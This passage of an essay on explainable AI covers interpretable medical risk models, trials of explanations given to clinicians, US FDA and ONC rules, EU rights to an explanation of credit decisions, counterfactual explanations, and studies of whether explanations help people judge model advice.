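One of the project's methods produced plain rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

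The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it. On one dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the network.

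Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. About 11% of the patients had died. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with ten terms for pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

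The GAMs beat both black boxes. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were roughly level with the better GAM. Much of the GAM's lead over logistic regression came from its smooth curves. When it instead used the age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

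The GAM also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but its graph for asthma makes this obvious. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Two other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. An odd curve for heart rate led them to a flaw in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

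The case is strong evidence that testing a model on held-back patients isn't enough. Asthmatic patients in the test data received the same intensive care and did just as well, so the dangerous pattern would, if anything, have improved the AUC. The model predicted the risk of death under the care patients received, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without that care.

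The asthma pattern is weaker evidence that doctors need interpretable models at the bedside. Researchers noticed it while studying a whole model, not while treating a patient. No hospital used the networks, so nobody knows whether they would have harmed anyone. Redrawing the asthma graph also takes some guesswork, because few asthmatic patients in the data went without intensive care.

Post-hoc methods can also reveal such mistakes in models that are not interpretable. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how DeGrave and colleagues used these methods to examine models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and found that the models relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images. The article also describes a model of deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. That pattern is real but almost useless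 to a doctor, who already knows that the priest was called because the patient was likely to die.

### What clinicians ask for

Interview studies suggest that clinicians want to know whether a model fits the patient in front of them, when it tends to fail, and what they should do next. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni et al., 2019) reports interviews with intensive care and emergency medicine staff, who wanted to see which facts about the patient were behind a prediction, mainly so that they could compare the prediction with their own judgement when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know in which situations the model was unreliable.

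*"Hello AI"* (Cai et al., 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. Besides reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted the kind of information they would want about a new colleague, such as the model's strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do.

Clinicians who already use a model may care less about how it works. Henry and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians at hospitals with a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians used the system without knowing much about machine learning. They trusted it because of their own experience with it, their colleagues' opinions and evidence that it worked.

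*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists similar questions to ask before trusting a tool, including what decision it changes, whether its developers studied "patients like mine", and what happens when it is wrong. A tool that only "predicts deterioration" fails the first question, because nobody has decided whether a warning should lead to an extra test, a bedside visit or a transfer to another ward.

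A feature attribution doesn't directly answer any of these questions. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM that used almost 4,000 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning. The four main reasons were the patient's 40 earlier hospital stays in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. A doctor with the patient's record open would already know this and couldn't change it. The next two reasons, large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, were more helpful because they suggested an infection that wasn't responding to treatment and probably heart disease.

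Attributions are also a poor guide to when a model is wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the inputs that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to incorrect ones, which may help an engineer find the cause of common errors. But according to the checklist, the two groups can overlap, in which case correct and incorrect predictions appear to have the same reasons.

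Clinicians' time limits how much explanation they can use. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift, reading the explanations takes half an hour at 90 seconds each, but just over three minutes at 10 seconds each. An explanation that works well for a hospital's safety committee may therefore take too long to read on the ward.

### Doctors with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

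Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help, then six with predictions from a model. The model was sound for three of the six and deliberately biased for the other three, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also got an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, the heat map often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias.

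Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed this, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the sound model did good. The heat maps reduced that harm by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it gives no good reason to expect one.

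Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be biased in this systematic way. Someone who doesn't expect this kind of mistake may not see a highlighted patch of bone as a warning, so heat maps might work better after clinicians have had some training. The participants also worked through written cases online, with no real patient to examine and nothing at stake.

### Later trials

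In most later trials, explanations added little accuracy beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three stages in that order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

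The most encouraging result is from dermatology. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The AI's explanations named and located features that dermatologists look for. Adding them to the AI's predictions raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on melanomas and on moles) by a statistically significant 2.8 points. That is about half an image per dermatologist, but a small improvement matters if it means finding more cancers. Explanations in a specialist's own vocabulary may be better than heat maps, although one trial with 16 images is too little evidence to be sure.

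Explanations also make doctors more willing to follow a model's advice. Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 doctors how much blood to order before an operation, showed them a model's recommendation, and let them revise their answer. They measured the "weight of advice", the share of the distance that a doctor moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

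The weight given to advice measures how far doctors move from their first decision toward the recommendation. A surgeon who first orders two units, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation. A higher weight is an improvement only when the advice is good.

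In a 2024 study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays, Prinster and colleagues compared good and bad advice. Some explanations marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and others showed similar images from earlier cases.

| Physicians' accuracy | Area marked | Similar images |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Wrong advice led to much worse results with either kind of explanation. Marking the area helped considerably when the advice was right and may have been slightly harmful when it was wrong. On these figures, marking the area gives better results overall unless the model is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. An explanation that slightly increases overreliance can therefore still be worth having if the model is accurate, although it doesn't help patients whose cases the model gets wrong.

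*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024) suggests why explanations fail to help doctors catch errors. In a simulated ward, 19 intensive-care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, and were asked to prescribe fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system, either safe or unsafe, with several kinds of explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the accompanying explanations. Apparently they noticed that something was wrong but didn't turn to the explanation to find out what. The explanations they rated as useful also weren't the ones they had looked at longest, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews and surveys.

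The evidence is thin overall. The 2026 review rated only 8 of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. One of those eight found that counterfactual explanations improved understanding and trust, but its 118 participants were not experts. Another was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions. None of the trials described here tested a language model that could answer a doctor's questions about a case, which is now an obvious alternative to a heat map.

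### Is proof of accuracy enough?

Some scholars think clinicians should ask for proof that a model works and worry less about explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already do this with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is a poor substitute for careful testing. London concludes that a rule favouring explainable models over more accurate ones could harm patients.

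Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, mainly because they think the available explanations are bad. A heat map can show that a model relied on one part of a lung, but not which feature there it used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was the one she would have looked for. Ghassemi et al. recommend thorough validation on different groups of patients instead, although they accept that post-hoc explanations can help developers find faults.

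The usual reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to treat individual patients. If a model is right for 95% of patients, a doctor who uses it for 40 patients should expect about two mistakes, but the figure doesn't help her find them. An explanation might help if it showed that the model had ignored something important or relied on something irrelevant.

This reply is right about what doctors need, but explanations don't always provide it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heat maps often highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray, and clinicians still followed the model. The drug comparison suggests another way to catch errors in individual cases. Doctors can protect a patient on lithium without understanding how the drug works, because they regularly measure the level in her blood. For a model, the equivalent might be a second test, or a warning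 that the patient is unlike those in the training data.

London's argument also has a weakness, because models are rarely tested as well as drugs are. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. A typical validation study only checks a model's predictions against old records, and the asthma pattern would have passed that check. A trial in which the model helped to decide who went home might have exposed the problem, but only if it included enough asthmatic patients, and some of them might have died. Reading the model first would have been safer and cheaper than running such a trial.

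The two sides partly have different readers in mind. The case for explanation is strongest before a hospital starts to use a model, when experts have days to look for patterns like the one for asthma. It is weakest at the bedside, the setting that most of the trials used or tried to imitate. But those trials tested explanations of black boxes, so they leave open whether a doctor would catch more mistakes with a GAM.

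### The FDA's test

American law gives developers a reason to explain their software to doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, the law has excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four conditions:

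1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

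According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and by describing plainly how they developed and validated the algorithm. The pathologists asked Cai and colleagues for much of the same information. Like a product label, it mostly describes the software as a whole rather than explaining a single prediction.

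The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency used to expect software to give a list of options but now tolerates a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is more convenient for a busy doctor, but a list shows her that there are alternatives.

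The FDA also changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions. Such software used to fail the third condition. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that urgency now counts against the fourth condition instead, because a doctor may have no time to review the software's reasons. Covington adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within minutes would probably fail the fourth condition, however good its explanation.

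Software that fails a condition is regulated as a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. The law therefore accommodates both sides of the argument about accuracy, since a developer can either let doctors check the reasoning or submit the software to the FDA. But submission doesn't always require a new clinical trial, because the FDA clears many devices for being similar to an older one. Developers of software that reads X-rays don't have this choice, because the software fails the first condition whatever explanation it provides.

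The fourth condition also concerns the software's intended function rather than what doctors manage to do with it. A developer can describe the algorithm clearly and still have users who accept every wrong recommendation. Judging by the trials, testing whether doctors catch mistakes deliberately planted in the recommendations would protect patients better than a well-written description.

### The end of the model label in health records

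Separate rules cover the software that stores patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that comes with a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed in tests. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to ask their managers and suppliers to show them these attributes.

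Less than two years later, ONC abolished the requirement. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October, and most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026. Suppliers will no longer have to show the attributes. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that they will also no longer have to meet the certification requirements for managing the risks of their predictive tools.

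ONC had set out its reasons in a proposal in the Federal Register (2025). Suppliers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis software could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed these benefits weren't appearing. Suppliers also complained that the rule applied to certified record systems but not to similar tools sold by many other companies.

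The complaint about uneven treatment is reasonable, but the argument from lack of evidence is less persuasive. Hospitals had had access to the attributes for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and a hospital that rejected a bad tool after reading its label would have had little reason to announce it. The expected saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more, so the cost of the labels can't be inferred from it.

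*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), on the blog Nonalgorithmic, reports that most people who commented on the proposal opposed dropping the labels. Some argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. This would explain why clinicians ask for such information in interviews but don't open it on the ward. Someone needs to check once whether a model suits a hospital's patients, but it shouldn't be a doctor on a night shift.

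A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with a supplier, although a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it or the staff to use it. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves a rule against discrimination as the main federal protection.

Hospitals can also learn where a model fails by recording what happens when people check it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI that decides whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the software hadn't. Some of these may have been uncertain cases that the software was right to refer to them, so the 58% isn't an error rate. A hospital that kept a similar record of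 its sepsis alerts, with the reason for each override and what happened to the patient, could tell its doctors which patients the model tends to get wrong.

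## What is a refused person entitled to know, and can they use it?

A person turned down by a model usually learns about the model afterwards, from the one decision made about her, whereas a hospital can test a model before anyone relies on it. In the United States, a refused borrower is entitled to the main reasons for the refusal. European law gives people a broader right to an explanation, and the leading case on that right arose from a refused mobile phone contract.

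### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that the information was a trade secret.

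According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019. The company had sent her a score and told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which the court found inadequate. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had given her no further information. The score the company sent CK also showed very good credit, which was at odds with her refusal.

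CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. For the loan scorecard, that would mean the applicant's own column and the full table of points. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the EU's top court whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this much disclosure.

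On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must meet this duty even if its model is complicated. The explanation is meant to let CK give her side and contest the decision.

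The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Bauer and colleagues read this as a counterfactual explanation. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna judges, so a lender can't assume that a counterfactual will always be enough.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person sees. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. American courts were more lenient with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They accepted its secrecy where there was a separate rationale for the decision, according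 to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026).

CK has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If the company's real assessment differed from the good score it sent her, it must also explain the difference. But she has no automatic right to the list of other people's scores, so she may need an official or a judge to check whether the explanation matches what the company did.

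The ruling came more than five years after CK first won in Austria. The phone contract would have cost her about €640 over that time, and few people in her position would think that amount worth going to court over.

### Three European rights

Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who helped propose counterfactual explanations, argued in 2017 that there was no such right. The ruling in CK's case largely settles the question.

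The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. This left a gap, because a credit agency could say that it only supplied a score, and a lender could say that its own staff made the decision. The Court closed much of the gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Górski explains that producing a score now counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

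Two newer laws add rights of their own. The table compares all three.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
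| What she can learn | The logic involved and the consequences for her | How the lender assessed her, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What else she can do | Usually, ask for a human to step in, give her view and contest the decision | Ask for a human to step in, give her view and request a review | Nothing under this article |
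| Does it apply yet? | Yes | Yes, since 20 November 2026 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but it may be unusable until 2 December 2027 |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful for a refused borrower because she doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated or that the lender relied heavily on a score. However, a directive works through national laws. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for member states to pass them. The directive also covers only consumer credit, so it might not have helped CK with a phone contract.

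In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. Anyone who relied on it today would have to argue that a system is high-risk before the rules that make it so take effect.

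Credit scoring is one of the listed uses (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but Article 86 may never matter much to borrowers. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore replaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to job applicants, because it could apply when a recruiter reads a software ranking and then makes her own decision, which the GDPR right may not cover.

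None of the three laws specifies exactly what an explanation must contain. Before the 2025 ruling in CK's case, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had held that a company need only disclose how much each factor counts overall. For the loan scorecard, this would mean telling the applicant the maximum points for each item, but not why the lender refused her. In the SCHUFA case, an adviser to the EU's top court had argued that people should get both the overall weights and the reasons for their own result. The 2025 ruling fits the adviser's view better because, under it, the right covers the result as well as the method.

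### What would have got the loan approved?

Our applicant scored 555 and needed 600. Suppose the scorecard gives 60 points to applicants who use less than 30% of their card limit. She uses 80% of hers and gets 15 points. If her card use had been below 30%, she would have scored 555 − 15 + 60 = 600, and the lender would have approved the loan.

This is a good explanation in many ways, because it is short, accurate and specific. Suppose her limit is £5,000. To get her £4,000 balance below £1,500, she must repay a little over £2,500, which would take eight months at £320 a month.

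It isn't the only change that would have worked, though. Suppose also that card use below 50% earns 40 points.

| Change | Points gained | New total | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use below 30% | 45 | 600 | Yes, with £2,500 |
| Payment history up from 30 points to 75 | 45 | 600 | Only by waiting for old missed payments to count less |
| Card use below 50%, and income in the top band | 25 + 20 | 600 | Perhaps, with a better-paid job |

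The lender has to choose which of these to tell her. Software usually looks for the smallest change, but £2,500 of debt and two years of waiting have no obvious common measure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) treats any such measure of similarity as questionable because it depends on the context. Someone with savings would want the first option, and someone about to start a better job would want the third.

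A counterfactual also describes a result without saying how to reach it. Karimi and colleagues, cited by Huang and Grote, point out that changing one fact often changes others. Our applicant might move to a cheaper flat to save the £2,500. If a new address earns no points, she loses the 20 she had for time at her old one. She then scores 580 and the lender refuses her again, although she did what the explanation suggested. She could also reach the target without repaying anything if her card company raised her limit to £13,500, because her card use would fall below 30%.

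The lender may also change the model while she is saving. If it refits the scorecard and card use below 30% now earns 50 points, she ends up at 590. The lender could solve this by promising to approve her if she meets the target within a year. It would then have to accept some borrowers whom its new model rates as too risky, but without such a promise the explanation is only a guess about what will get her approved.

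Explanations of black-box models can also mislead. The thousand-tree ensemble might approve the applicant at 29% card use but refuse her at 10%, for instance because few past borrowers with her other characteristics used so little credit. Most people told that 29% would have been enough will assume that 10% is even better. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such everyday readings can be false when a model's boundary between approval and refusal is complicated. The paper proposes attaching an explanation card to each explanation, with an interpretation that holds for that model. Another solution is to force the model to treat lower card use as never worse, as the researchers did with some of the curves in the trade credit study.

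### Contesting a refusal

A counterfactual can be valuable as evidence even when the refused person can't act on it. Górski gives the example of a borrower who learns that the lender would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. She can't get younger, but she may be able to show that the model discriminates by age.

Huang and Grote therefore separate recourse from contestability, which they define as giving a person information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked. She doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong, but her evidence must show a serious enough possibility of error to require a review. Recourse assumes that the model was right and the applicant should change. Someone who contests a decision assumes that the model was wrong, and the company may prefer that she not find the evidence she needs.

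One explanation will rarely serve both purposes. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant called Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change, the extra year of experience, gives him sensible career advice but hides the evidence of discrimination.

It is hard to give a refused applicant every relevant counterfactual. A model may pass a test on race alone and a test on sex alone but still favour white men over everyone else, so combinations need testing too. Three such characteristics have 7 combinations, counting each one alone, and ten have 1,023. Many models also have no input for race or sex but use facts correlated with them, such as a postcode, so changing only the applicant's race would have no effect.

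Even the right counterfactual may need other evidence to support it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, kept being turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and had little effect on how well he could work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same result and explanation might not.

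Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Suppose the lender has recorded a stranger's missed payments against our applicant, and without them she would have 75 points for payment history instead of 30. Her correct total is 600, so the lender should have approved the loan. If it tells her only about card use, she may spend eight months paying off £2,500 to make up for the lender's error. A copy of her data would have shown her the error straight away, so the right of access is an important addition to the right to an explanation.

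### Can people spot a wrong refusal?

The largest experiment on explained credit decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 adults online. Each participant read descriptions of five invented loan applicants, imagined being each one, and chose whether to accept or challenge the loan decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

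Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one of these, the algorithm used incorrect data, which showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of past debt collection alone. In the last, it ignored an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave people one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but left out how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction of effect. The third combined the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the share of people who judged each case correctly with three of the explanations.

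| Decision | All available data | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on incorrect data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 36% | 31% |

People who saw how the algorithm worked were therefore worse at noticing its flaws. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule made sense. People who saw only the data accepted the correct refusal as often as everyone else, so they weren't just more suspicious in general.

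Yet 72% of the people who saw only the data felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the figure was 4 to 6 points higher among those who got the other explanations. People in the latter groups were also much more likely to say that they had enough information. A lender that asked its customers which explanation they preferred could easily choose one that made them worse at catching its mistakes.

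Only 46% of the people who saw the data list could say what role the algorithm played in the decision, compared with about 34% of those who also saw the rule. Telling people which factors mattered did help them name the most important one.

The experiment has limits that matter for the law. Nobody in it had actually been refused a loan. Every group got some explanation, so it can't show whether explanations are better than nothing. It also tested only whether people noticed a problem, not whether they could get a lender to fix it. The last two errors are hard to use in practice. Belton and colleagues called those refusals wrong because the decisions didn't match the predictions of the researchers' own simple model, but a lender may be free to turn down rich applicants with past debts. Incorrect data are much better grounds for a complaint, and over 90% of people spotted them with every kind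 of explanation. But the experiment showed the correct data on the same screen, while our applicant would have to get the lender's records and compare them with her own.

Belton and colleagues also mention two earlier studies of whether people find automated decisions fair. In one, the type of explanation mattered less than the situation in which the algorithm was used. In the other, with 160 participants, the type of explanation affected how fair people thought the decisions were. Neither finding shows that explanations made people better at contesting a decision.

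### Legal explanations that don't help

Several legal scholars now doubt that the explanations companies provide are useful. Górski calls them a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company complies on paper while the customer learns nothing she can use. Most explanation tools were made for engineers. When researchers showed lawyers texts with the most influential passages highlighted, the lawyers struggled to make sense of them because they were used to facts and arguments. A bank customer would probably find a chart of SHAP scores even harder to understand. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly argues that explanation rights reassure people without resolving a deep mismatch between legal reasoning and the way models work.

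Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe what happened in her brain as she decided. She can't simply say that an expert told her what to do. By the same standard, a lender would tell our applicant that her card balance is 80% of her limit, why it considers this relevant to whether she will repay, how much the score influenced the decision, and how she can ask a person to review it.

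She would probably prefer that letter to a chart. But a justification can be persuasive without being faithful to the model. If the ensemble refused her because of her postcode, a skilled writer could still produce an equally sensible letter about her card. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an account of the principles that the company "actually applied", so a lender needs a faithful explanation first, which it can then translate into reasons that a customer understands.

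Górski's criticism also applies more to lists of weights than to counterfactuals, which ordinary people understand easily. Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual chosen by the company is often inadequate, but they think the format can be improved. They propose letting a refused person test her own changes on the model, up to a fixed number of times, so that the company no longer controls which counterfactuals she sees. Our applicant could see what happens if her payment history is corrected, and then if only her postcode changes.

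The tests would take very little computing. The large lender described earlier refuses 300,000 people a month. If each of them ran ten tests, the model would run 3 million times, far fewer than the billion runs that SHAP could need. The risk that a rival copies the model is a bigger concern, and one reason to limit the number of tests.

Applicants would also need to know what to test. In the British experiment, about half of the people who saw all the data still missed that the algorithm had ignored a large income, and someone who doesn't suspect a problem won't test for it. Bauer and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary between credit-scoring companies and consumers produce explanation reports. It could run the same tests for thousands of people and notice patterns that no single applicant could see, such as decisions that keep reversing when the postcode changes. It could also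 examine trade secrets without passing them on. Somebody would have to pay for it, but it might have given CK her answer without years in court over a phone contract.

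## Do explanations help people judge a model's advice?

A refused loan applicant usually reads one explanation, about her own case, while a loan officer who works with a model may read fifty a day and must decide each time whether to take the model's advice. An explanation helps him if it leads him to accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. If it only makes him accept more advice, good and bad alike, his decisions improve when the model is better than he is, but the lender could then do better still by letting the model decide alone.

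### A readable model and an odd flat

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model they can interpret. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether they showed or hid its weights. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

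In the first experiment, each person guessed what the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, then estimated the flat's real price. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its output. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. For ordinary flats, following the predictions more closely would have improved people's estimates, because the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions.

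The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this flat $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on their screens. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

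Based on the other two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among people who were also warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Because the warning described the flat and not the model, a lender could add a similar one to a black box just as easily.

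### Accepting advice whether it is right or wrong

Several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that only made people defer to the model more often would therefore have appeared to help.

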